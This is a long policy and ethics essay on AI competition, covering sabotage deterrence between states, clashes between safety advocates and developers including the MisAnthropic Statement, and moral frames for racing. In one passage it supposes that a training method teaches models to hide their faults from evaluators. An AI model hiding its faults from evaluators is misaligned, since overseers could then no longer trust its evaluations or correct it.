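Rivals must threaten more damage when their sabotage is less reliable. Suppose V is 10. If rivals have an 80% chance of stopping the project, they need to threaten a loss of only 2.5, perhaps a ruined training run and some damaged equipment. If they have a 30% chance, they need to threaten a loss of more than 23.

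*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. Better security also has a legitimate purpose, which is to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing powerful models. A company that protects its model from theft may therefore unintentionally weaken the restraint on its own government.

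They also object that sabotage could escalate into a military conflict, and that deterrence would probably only slow AI development, since states would eventually find ways around it. The risk of escalation is the more serious problem, because even a temporary delay could be very valuable if safety researchers used the time well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still count deterrence among the promising alternatives to racing. They think it is especially important to consider deterrence when there is strong evidence that a catastrophe, or an adversary's decisive advantage, is close.

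The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than the name MAIM implies. Mutual assured destruction deters a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. MAIM has to deter a stage of research, which may consist of gradual improvements inside a company that also sells software. Rivals may act too late if they wait until they are certain, but acting early risks attacking an ordinary project. The threat also needs the implicit promise that Schelling described, here that rivals will leave a state alone if it holds back.

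### When sabotage is the equilibrium

Root's RAND study opens with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which both countries choose sabotage. In MAIM, sabotage is a punishment that a state can avoid by holding back. A promise to leave a restrained rival alone does not help in the one-round game, because both countries choose at the same time and neither can base its decision on what the other has done.

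Invented payoffs can illustrate the difference. Suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 1.

Repeating the game each year would normally help the countries cooperate. Let δ be the probability that the game continues for another year, and suppose each country responds to any sabotage by sabotaging in every later year. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) to each country. Sabotaging first is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ), because the attacker gets 4 in the first year and 1 in each later year. Cooperation is therefore stable if δ is at least one third.

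Root nevertheless finds that repetition makes competition worse in the setting of AGI, as do two other additions, destabilising "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. The invented payoffs suggest one way this could happen. Suppose that successful one-sided sabotage has a probability w of giving the attacker enough time to build a wonder weapon, after which it gets 4 every year and need not fear retaliation. Cooperation is then stable only if:

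δ ≥ 1/(3(1 − w))

| Chance that sabotage leads to a wonder weapon | Chance of another year needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 67% |
| Above 67% | No chance is high enough |

Repeated competition supports cooperation only while a state whose rival breaks an agreement can still retaliate the next year. If one breakthrough can end the contest, each year also brings a new opportunity to end it. Cooperation is harder still when pre-emptive strikes are possible, because a state that expects an attack may prefer to attack first, and its rival can reason the same way.

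Root's last extension adds risks that accumulate, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. In the one-round example, suppose that sabotage by either side creates a shared danger that lowers each country's payoff by 2, perhaps because stolen models reach terrorists. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is then worth 2 instead of 4, while cooperating with it is still worth 3, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

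Nonproliferation is a narrower aim than a slowdown. The United States and China could cooperate to keep the most dangerous systems from everyone else while still racing each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited the spread of nuclear weapons while building thousands of their own.

### Limits and resilience

Verified limits would address the race itself. They are easiest to imagine for large data centres, which need specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and check how operators used them. The Action Plan already recommends exploring ways to confirm where advanced chips are, though as a means of enforcing export controls. Limits on research ideas would be much harder to check, and as training methods improve, a state could do more with a cluster small enough to hide.

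In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND worries about what either country might do if it thought the other was about to reach superintelligence. He recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than threats of preventive war. Assurance matters because each government has to believe that the other is not about to use a breakthrough against it. Resilience, the ability to withstand an attack or accident, gives a government less reason to panic if an assurance turns out to be false.

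*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts more weight on what the United States can do alone. The country would aim to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. It would do this by making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

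Such preparations do not require China's consent, so they suit both a government that refuses to cooperate and one whose negotiations have failed. Some, such as stronger hospitals and backup power supplies, would threaten nobody, but others could restart the security dilemma. A defence that protected American data centres from every cyberattack would also protect an American bid for dominance, and China would have to decide whether to strike before the defence was finished.

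## Conflict between safety advocates and AI developers

The conflict between safety advocates and AI developers is not entirely zero-sum. Advocates often want to stop companies from doing something profitable, but developers would suffer in a catastrophe too, and many people belong to both groups. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. CIO Dive reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Nearly half of the first 1,130 or so people to sign the 2026 petition on pacing worked at Anthropic.

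### What each side would gain or lose

| Issue | What advocates want | Cost to developers | Benefit to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A ban | They give up what might be their most valuable product | Less risk of catastrophe, if the ban binds everyone |
| Speed | A legal limit | Later revenue | Time for safety work without losing ground to rivals |
| Incidents | Public disclosure | Embarrassment, lawsuits and new restrictions | Warnings about faults that their own models may share |
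| Testing | Outside checks before release | Delay and expense | Fewer accidents |
| Security | Protection of models from theft | Expense | Protection of their most valuable property |

A ban comes closest to pure conflict. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). Investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic shares in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and they would probably lose a lot if such a ban passed. But as in Papenhausen's game, a developer that fears losing the race as much as it wants to win would gain from a ban that also bound its rivals. The same is true of a speed limit,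 which hurts a company much less if its competitors also have to obey it.

The two sides have more in common on testing and security. Suppose an accident would lead to restrictions that cost a company $50 billion, and better testing would cut the chance of one from 4% to 2%. The testing would be worth up to $1 billion to the company, even if it cares only about profit. Public hostility can be expensive. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that after voters passed more than 30 local measures against data centres in November, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Those votes were about data centres, not escaped models, so they are only a rough guide to what an accident would cost.

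Safety advocates and AI developers mostly share an interest in preventing accidents, but they differ over publicizing small ones. An advocate may dread a large accident and still expect a small one to win support for regulation. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, was one of Amodei's reasons for calling for a slowdown. A developer would rather nobody heard about a small accident. The two sides are therefore likely to clash more over disclosing accidents than over preventing them.

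A bill can combine issues of both kinds. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and require developers to be more open about safety. Advocates disagreed about whether the bill was good enough. Those who want a ban may worry that a moderate law will make legislators think they have dealt with the problem.

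### Ngo's argument about power

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that safety advocates should pay more attention to how their strategies look to everyone else.

Ngo's first claim is that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, favours people who share its concerns when giving out jobs and grants, and tries to keep some research secret. Ngo thinks it does this more than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their results, feel that time is short and focus on elites.

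Ngo also claims that people resist others' attempts to gain power and pay little attention to the reasons given for them. This is sensible, because those who want power for its own sake can also offer good reasons. Critics have attacked the AI safety movement's billionaire funding and asked whose values AI will follow, and an accelerationist movement has formed around open-source AI.

The third claim is that the results of seeking power will vary increasingly widely. People who invest early in influence over AI could become very powerful if AI keeps growing in importance. But the competition for this influence will also attract people who are extremely good at winning it, so advocates who rely on gaining power will find it harder to succeed.

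Ngo recommends two remedies, legitimacy and competence. Legitimacy could come from informing the public, for example, or from designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power. Competence is needed because, as the danger becomes obvious, it will matter less whether officials worried about AI early and more whether they can respond sensibly under pressure. In a later addition, which may be the most useful part, Ngo warns against believing that it is your job to ensure that things go well. Someone who believes this will try to control other people, and their resistance will make that person more worried and lead them to seek more control.

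Readers' most obvious objection was that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any advocacy group, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was an attempt to stop it. Ngo added a note about working at OpenAI after readers asked for one. The post acknowledges that AI companies seek power and says that society already distrusts them for it. But if advocates gave up influence while developers kept theirs, developers would have more power over AI, so Ngo's advice could worsen the concentration of power.

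Another objection was that "be cooperative" can come to mean "do not press for what you believe". An advocate who proposes only what companies will accept may never mention the policy that would actually help. Ngo does not ask advocates to hold back in this way, and says that avoiding criticism can do more harm than the criticism itself. By Ngo's standard of legitimacy, an open campaign to persuade voters to ban superintelligence could be more cooperative than a private effort to place sympathetic officials in a ministry, even though a ban would cost companies much more.

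Readers also doubted that advocates form a single community or seek more power than, say, the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Ngo gave reasons for this comparison but no measurements. The second claim does not depend on the comparison, though, since outsiders may resist a group without comparing it with others.

### Working inside and protesting outside

A researcher inside a company can examine models before anyone else and change how colleagues build them. But the company also influences the researcher. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, and the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita told NPR that such large stakes could affect their decisions about safety. An employee whose advice is ignored can threaten to leave, but can carry out that threat only once.

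In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems by themselves. Coxon's warning made headlines around the world largely because Coxon had worked at the companies, so working at an AI company can make an advocate more effective after leaving.

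Outside pressure can also help safety staff who stay at AI companies. A manager who asks for another month of testing has a stronger case if legislators might otherwise impose a year's delay. But a hostile campaign can make colleagues suspicious of safety staff, and the company may then share less information with them.

*AISN #85*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes a dispute among advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible developers stay in the lead (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). These aims conflict directly when a talented engineer asks whether to join Anthropic. If the engineer joins, one group succeeds and the other fails, though both want to prevent the same catastrophe.

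### Money and elections

Elections are close to zero-sum because only one candidate can win each seat. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, had spent $72.3 million by November 6, 2026. Groups that favoured light regulation spent $27.9 million, while safety groups and populist critics of the industry spent $44.4 million. The leading industry network, Leading the Future, received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, and $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

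The industry's best-known target was Alex Bores, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Bores lost, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that the backlash against the spending had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin had an interest in saying so, and Bores might have gained support anyway. The case fits Ngo's claim that people resist attempts to gain power, although here the industry provoked the resistance. Defeating Bores did not remove the issue, since another candidate, Lasher, had co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill and supported a moratorium on data centres.

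All 11 candidates opposed by two populist groups lost in the November elections. This is weak evidence of the groups' influence, because Democrats won a landslide that year and campaign groups can choose races they expect to win. Hashim thinks few people voted based on AI outside some local races and ballot measures.

Polls suggest that AI and data centres mattered to many voters but were the top issue for very few. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites another poll, in which fewer than 0.5% named either as their most important issue. These results are compatible, because a voter can consider AI a major factor and still care more about the cost of living. Politicians therefore have reason to favour regulation, but most are unlikely to lose their seats over AI alone.

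According to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, the AI safety group Public First hid its support for a Colorado Democrat by spending through a PAC focused on Latino voters. Secrecy can prevent the kind of backlash that Leading the Future met, but only until someone finds out. Voters then have a reason to doubt the group's other campaigns.

Ngo may have underestimated how much even open campaigning could make AI safety a partisan issue. An anonymous reviewer of Ngo's post later argued that AI safety will become more partisan as it becomes more prominent, and that advocates can do little about this without changes to the American electoral system. Hashim thinks the Democratic victory makes strong AI legislation much more likely. But a law that only one party supports may not last long after the other returns to power. Advocates may have to choose between acting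 quickly while their allies are in office and taking longer to win support from both parties.

### Forcing an outcome on everyone

A more extreme strategy is the pivotal act, in which one group, usually with the help of powerful AI, prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has given the example of melting all the world's advanced AI chips, though he says this would not work.

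In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that a laboratory does harm even by planning to shut down its rivals by force. Rivals who learn of the plan have a reason to race or to interfere with the laboratory. Its own employees may also distrust colleagues who are comfortable imposing their will on everyone else. Critch rejected the assumption that if the world needs to stop dangerous AI projects, a single laboratory has to do it. A laboratory could instead show others evidence of the danger and leave governments and other institutions to act on it.

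Papenhausen's stag hunt supports Critch's point about rivals. The more a competitor fears losing, the more assurance it needs before it holds back, and losing looks much worse when a rival plans to disable every other project. The plan could therefore provoke the race it is meant to prevent.

Supporters of pivotal acts can reply that persuasion fails if a single careless developer could destroy the world and governments act too late. Some also distinguish between being able to take over the world and doing so, and say a group could block dangerous AI while otherwise leaving governments alone. Ngo answers that outsiders cannot easily check a promise of such restraint. A group able to destroy every advanced chip could probably coerce governments too, so everyone else would have to trust its intentions.

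Asking a government to stop dangerous projects is different because it gives the advocates little extra power and leaves the decision to officials whom voters or courts may be able to restrain. Ngo thinks even this can provoke resistance if the rules let safety advocates decide which models are allowed. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan might face such resistance if most of them came from the same small community.

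### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, both signed. Some signatories have businesses in the same industry, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. In *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told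 Constantin (2026) that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all saw danger in a company that convinces itself "its own dominance is the greater good".

The signatories allege that Anthropic races to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape control, uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation".

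Anthropic accepts most of the facts behind the first accusation. In October, Calvin published a list of criticisms that included $500 billion in deals for computing power and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei called these ordinary business that began before the call for pacing. Amodei also defended staying at the frontier as part of the race to the top. The disagreement is over whether racing is a reasonable way to make AI safer.

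The charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety pledges is partly unfair. Anthropic did weaken them, but it publicly defended the most important change, dropping its unilateral commitment to pause. Calvin complains more specifically about a second, weaker set of rules, which has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

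"Self-serving regulation" can mean opposite things to different signatories. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, while accelerationists usually complain that regulation is too strict and protects established companies. Anthropic's critics found some evidence in a leaked draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but pointed out that the company had argued for a stronger version of California's AI transparency law than the state passed.

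More broadly, Amodei argues that Anthropic has made sacrifices for safety, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and accepting a conflict with the Pentagon. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company still holds to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business or political pressure.

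The signatories don't share an aim for AI, since Elmore wants to pause development and Verdon wants to speed it up. Anthropic is closer to Elmore than Verdon is, at least in what it says about the danger. There is also a factual disagreement about how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks very good if its methods can solve the problem, but the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is much too hard for those methods. Someone who thinks the problem is that hard can believe Amodei is completely sincere and still want Anthropic to stop.

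The signatories share a distrust of a powerful company that promises to restrain itself. Anthropic's structure only partly addresses this distrust. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect its mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but NPR reports that the seven co-founders could dissolve the trust with the support of a majority of voting shareholders. Independent enforcement might satisfy people who mainly distrust the company's promises, but it would not satisfy those who think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely.

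The statement could also hurt Anthropic without helping safety. If engineers turn down Anthropic and join OpenAI or Google, advocates of a slowdown gain little, because those companies are in the same race. The campaign is more likely to help if it increases support for rules that bind all the competitors. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and one of the signatories, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. Anthropic could do more to meet that standard by using its money and political influence to campaign for binding limits on every developer, including itself.

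## Moral frames and the strategies they allow

Soares's claim that Anthropic has a responsibility to change its circumstances is a moral one, and no payoff table can confirm or refute it. A strategic description of the AI race covers what each competitor can do and what it would gain, while a moral description also covers who could get hurt, whether they agreed to the risk, and which acts are wrong even when they benefit the competitor.

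Suppose Google moves a month ahead of OpenAI, either by finding a better training method or by secretly corrupting OpenAI's data. Most people would see a large moral difference between the two, but if the results for both companies are the same, so is the payoff table. Payoff tables can also leave out most of the people affected. In Papenhausen's game, each competitor loses 9 in a catastrophe, but the payoffs omit the billions of other people who would suffer.

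Business ethics, the ethics of war, social contract theory and the ethics of rights each offer a frame for judging how rivals behave. The main works on these frames are not about AI, but their principles affect what AI competitors may do.

### Competition as a contest

In 1968 the writer Albert Carr argued in the Harvard Business Review that business has its own ethics, as poker does. Poker players may hide their strength and mislead each other about their cards, and nobody thinks less of them for it. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* (Lee, 2006) quotes Carr's remark that in poker it is "right and proper to bluff a friend". By this reasoning, an AI company may let its rivals believe that its next model is months away when the model is nearly ready.

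Part of Carr's case is that many business people accept such practices and need them to survive, but that doesn't make the practices right. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, separates claims that people in adversarial jobs often confuse. Politicians may expect their opponents to slander them without consenting to it. The rules of politics may permit slander even if fairness does not. A practice may do more good than harm and still leave some people worse off. Applbaum thinks the weaker claim in each pair may be true but justifies little, while the stronger one would justify a lot but is false.

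Heath (2007), in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, gives a better reason for allowing hard competition. Two petrol stations on the same street would both earn more if neither cut its prices, but drivers benefit from the price cuts. Heath sees competition as a prisoner's dilemma that society deliberately leaves unsolved because outsiders gain from it, and antitrust law forbids the sellers to solve it by agreeing to keep prices up.

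This also explains why some tactics are unacceptable. In 1994 associates of the figure skater Tonya Harding attacked her rival, Nancy Kerrigan, and injured her leg. Unlike practising harder, injuring a rival does not give spectators better skating. That year, Hungarian paprika makers ground old lead paint into the spice to improve its colour. Buyers could not tell, so honest producers came under pressure to do the same.

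Heath concludes that companies should not profit from market failures, such as pollution that harms others or dangers that buyers cannot see. They should not cheat, exploit loopholes or lobby against rules that would correct a market failure. They also should not copy a rival's misconduct. Because a company that refuses to copy it may lose, the rival's misconduct can excuse the copying but cannot justify it. Heath admits that competitive pressure would probably stop any company from following all these rules at present.

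### Competition as war

War permits acts that no contest does, such as destroying factories and killing people, but it has rules. Soldiers may not target civilians. An attack must be necessary, meaning nothing less harmful would achieve its aim. It must also be proportionate, meaning the harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military gain.

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, allows an exception to the ban on attacking civilians in what Winston Churchill called a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. From the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, a Nazi victory looked likely, and Britain's only offensive weapon was a bomber force that could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Walzer reluctantly concludes that Britain could justifiably bomb German cities in that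 period. By July 1942 the emergency had passed, because the Soviet Union and the United States had given Britain other ways to win, and most of the civilians killed in the raids died after that.

Philosophers disagree about this exception. Some just war theorists consider the protection of civilians absolute, as Primoratz notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*. Lund (2011) defends a tightly limited exception in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* discusses the further problem of whether an enemy could invoke the exception too. If so, the United States and China might each claim an emergency because of what the other was building.

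A government that feared a rival's superintelligence could plausibly call the danger horrifying, but it would also have to show that the danger was close and that nothing less extreme would avert it. Even then, racing would be harder to justify than the bombing was. In Walzer's wager, a leader commits a limited crime to prevent an immeasurable evil, whereas a race to superintelligence would risk one immeasurable evil to prevent another. It would also endanger neutral countries and the government's own citizens. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might nevertheless tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

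A project started in an emergency can also continue after the emergency ends. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb were refugees who feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that Germany had made little progress, but by then the decision belonged to politicians, who used the bomb on Japan. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would never have lifted a finger." Anyone who justifies an AI project by a rival's progress should therefore decide in advance what evidence about the rival would lead them to end the project, and who would have the power to stop it.

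American leaders defended that decision by arguing that the bomb would prevent an even bloodier invasion. Walzer replies that the invasion was necessary only because the United States demanded unconditional surrender, and that it should have tried negotiating first. Similarly, if a government needs to race for advanced AI only because it wants dominance, and a secure balance is available, its own aims create that need.

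Companies have a much weaker claim to this exception than governments do. Walzer does not think individuals may attack innocent people even to save their own lives. His exception is for political communities facing destruction, which is far worse than a company losing its customers.

### Competition under an agreement

The philosopher David Gauthier starts from self-interest and asks when people have reason to limit it. *No Need for Morality* (Gauthier, 1982) argues that people in a perfectly competitive market need no moral limits on self-interest, because the pursuit of private gain already leads to an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. *Morals by Agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) also argues that where self-interest does lead to a bad result for everyone, it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements with others who will keep them too,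 so people owe restraint to those who also show it.

In this frame, competitors' moral duties depend on which game they are in. Competitors in a prisoner's dilemma have reason to agree on restraint and keep their word. Two AI companies in a deadlock have nothing to agree on, so neither would owe it to the other to slow down.

They might still owe one to the public. Gauthier's perfect market has no externalities, which are effects on people who take no part in an activity or take part unwillingly. A shipowner who steers by a lighthouse that others paid for is a free-rider, who gains without making them worse off, while a factory owner who pollutes the air is a "parasite", who makes others bear part of the burden. A company that puts the public at risk to finish its model sooner is like the factory owner.

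Heath objects that Gauthier does not stress enough that perfect markets are impossible. That is a little unfair, since Gauthier's 1982 essay says that external effects are unavoidable in almost all contexts and that its ideal has no direct practical application. A more serious weakness of an ethics of agreement is that some people have nothing to offer. A farmer in Malawi cannot slow down OpenAI's research or promise it anything in return for care, and people who are not yet born cannot bargain at all. Gauthier's objection to parasites helps the farmer only if the companies accept it without getting anything in return.

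### Duties that do not depend on winning

A fourth frame begins with what people may not do to one another, whatever they stand to gain. On the strictest version, some acts, such as deliberately killing innocent people, are wrong even when they would prevent a catastrophe. However, most of the danger in an AI race comes from imposing risks on people whom nobody intends to harm.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, proposes two principles for such cases. Everyone has a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and everyone has a limited right to do things that put others at risk. Without the second principle, nobody would be allowed to drive a car or light a stove. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways around it. One is to count only risks above some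 threshold as violations of rights, and the other is to accept that rights are not absolute. On the second approach, a person who imposes a risk might owe compensation to those harmed, but compensation would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Thresholds have a different problem, which is that risks add up across models and companies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases. Several companies could each respect the threshold and together create a risk that none of them would accept.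 The threshold would have to cover the whole race, and somebody would have to divide the permitted risk among the competitors.

### Five strategies under four frames

The table applies each frame to five strategies. People who share a frame could still disagree about particular cases.

| Strategy | Contest | War | Agreement | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down alone | Optional, unless keeping up requires foul play | Wrong if it leaves citizens exposed to a worse danger | Owed only to rivals who also slow down | Required if racing imposes an unjustified risk |
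| Withholding a safety finding | Fair for trade secrets, foul for hidden dangers | Fair if an enemy could use it as a weapon | Fair unless rivals share theirs or outsiders bear the danger | Wrong if others need it to avoid serious harm |
| Misleading others about progress | Fair towards rivals, foul towards customers and regulators | Fair as a ruse, foul under a truce or treaty | Wrong towards those who deal honestly | Wrong if it involves lying, though silence may be acceptable |
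| Sabotaging a rival's training | Foul | A last resort for states | Wrong against a rival that shows restraint | Wrong if it endangers bystanders, and otherwise only to stop a grave threat |
| Lobbying to restrict a rival | Fair if the rule corrects a market failure | Fair if necessary and proportionate | Fair if the rule binds the lobbyist too | Fair if honest and respectful of the rival's rights |

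All four frames permit slowing down alone in at least some circumstances, so they differ mostly on when a competitor must do so. Under the contest frame, a company may settle for third place, just as a runner may train less. It must settle for less if the only way to keep up is to skip tests that protect the public. Under the duty frame, a company cannot excuse an unjustified risk by pointing out that its rivals impose one too. This restriction may apply most strongly to the leader. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company that mistreats a computer emulation of a human mind because its rivals would do the same, and argues that a front-runner has a special burden not to contribute to such a race.

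In the war frame, a government's duty to its own people may count against slowing down. This assumes that a rival's victory would endanger them more than losing control of AI would. If losing control is the greater danger, the same duty favours restraint.

A safety finding often includes both a warning and a solution, and a company can share the warning without the solution. Suppose Anthropic discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their faults from evaluators, and also works out how to prevent it. The solution may be a valuable trade secret, but the warning concerns a danger to the public, and withholding it resembles selling paprika without disclosing that it contains paint. Even in wartime, an army that finds a fault that could make both sides' missiles launch by accident has a strong reason to tell the enemy, and it can do so without explaining how its own missiles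 work. The hardest cases are those where attackers could use the warning to remove a safeguard. A company could then inform other developers and the authorities privately and delay publication.

Carr's defence of bluffing covers misleading rivals about one's progress only if nobody else relies on the bluff. A poker player deceives the people at the table, who are playing for their own money, but an AI company's investors, customers and regulators read the same announcements as its rivals. If a company pretends that a dangerous model is a year away, officials may postpone precautions that the public needs. If it exaggerates its progress, rivals may cut their testing to catch up.

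The same lie is worse once competitors have agreed to pace themselves, because hidden racing can undo the agreement, as it did in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Similarly, the laws of war allow an army to fool the enemy with dummy tanks, but not to pretend to surrender and then open fire, because afterwards nobody could safely accept a surrender. False reports to the inspectors of an AI agreement would damage trust in a comparable way.

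The frames differ most on sabotage. Heath gives blowing up a competitor's factory as an example of what firms would do if nobody regulated competition. Corrupting a competitor's training run is a less violent version of the same thing, and it does nothing for customers. Only the war frame includes a developed case for sabotage, chiefly as a way for states to deter each other.

The 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars* provides some support for that case. Walzer still rejects preventive war, but argues that "force-short-of-war", such as an embargo or a no-fly zone, can be justified to contain a brutal regime that has been aggressive or murderous before and may be so again. A cyberattack that ruined a training run and hurt nobody might qualify. His argument does not justify attacking a government merely because it is ahead. It also assumes that limited force avoids the unpredictable consequences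 of war, which does not hold if the government attacked might respond with missiles. The attacker must know what else the target is used for, since a data centre that trains models may also store a hospital's records.

Lobbying is harder to judge because the same bill can protect the public and burden a competitor. The contest and agreement frames suggest checking whether the rule addresses a harm that buyers and sellers would otherwise ignore, and whether the company would accept the rule if it were in its rival's place. A law that makes every frontier developer admit auditors could pass both checks. A law that grants licences only to companies that already have a large model would probably fail both, even if its supporters cited safety. A company that lobbied for the first law but quietly wrote in an exemption for itself would fail the second check, even though the public would be safer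 than with no law.

### Consent and bystanders

Much of the competition between AI companies is an ordinary contest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic entered the market knowing that rivals would undercut their prices and recruit their staff. If Google loses a large contract because OpenAI has a better model, Google has no moral complaint, and the customer is better off. Competing hard is acceptable here because the companies chose to take part and outsiders benefit.

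Neither condition holds for the part of the race that adds to the risk of catastrophe. The companies have accepted the risk of losing money, but the people who would die in a catastrophe have not agreed to risk their lives. Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, but the driver, unlike the company head, asks the passengers first. Expecting a risk is different from consenting to it, even if everybody knows about the race by now and more than a billion people use AI. People who refuse to use AI would face the same catastrophe as those who use it every day.

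Walzer makes a similar point about consent in war. Some Renaissance mercenaries chose to fight, and Walzer thinks a battle between armies of such men mainly wrongs the people whose fate it settles, not the soldiers. Desperately poor recruits are different because they had no real alternative. Napoleon is said to have boasted that he could sustain losses of 30,000 men a month. Walzer doubts he could have done so if he had needed to ask those men first. An AI company that had to ask the public before each increase in risk would probably take fewer risks too.

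The second condition fails for a different reason. AI may bring outsiders enormous benefits, but those come from having good AI. Racing only makes them arrive sooner, with whatever extra danger comes from less testing. If that danger outweighs the time saved, the race resembles athletes taking steroids, except that most of the people at risk are bystanders.

An executive may answer that the job is to serve shareholders and that regulators are responsible for everyone else. But a promise to a client or an investor cannot create a right to wrong a third person. Applbaum imagines a country called Roland, where people cheat and poison one another only as trustees for somebody else and therefore consider themselves virtuous, though their victims are no better off. Applbaum also writes that "Invisible hands don't violate people—people violate people," so appealing to the market does not excuse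 the harm either.

The best reply is that although nobody asked the bystanders, their lack of consent does not settle the matter. No railway, power station or vaccination programme has had the consent of everyone it puts at risk, and Häggström grants that giving each individual a veto would halt technological progress. Slowing down also affects people who never agreed to it. For example, if AI would cure a cancer a year earlier, slowing down would mean that some patients die during that year.

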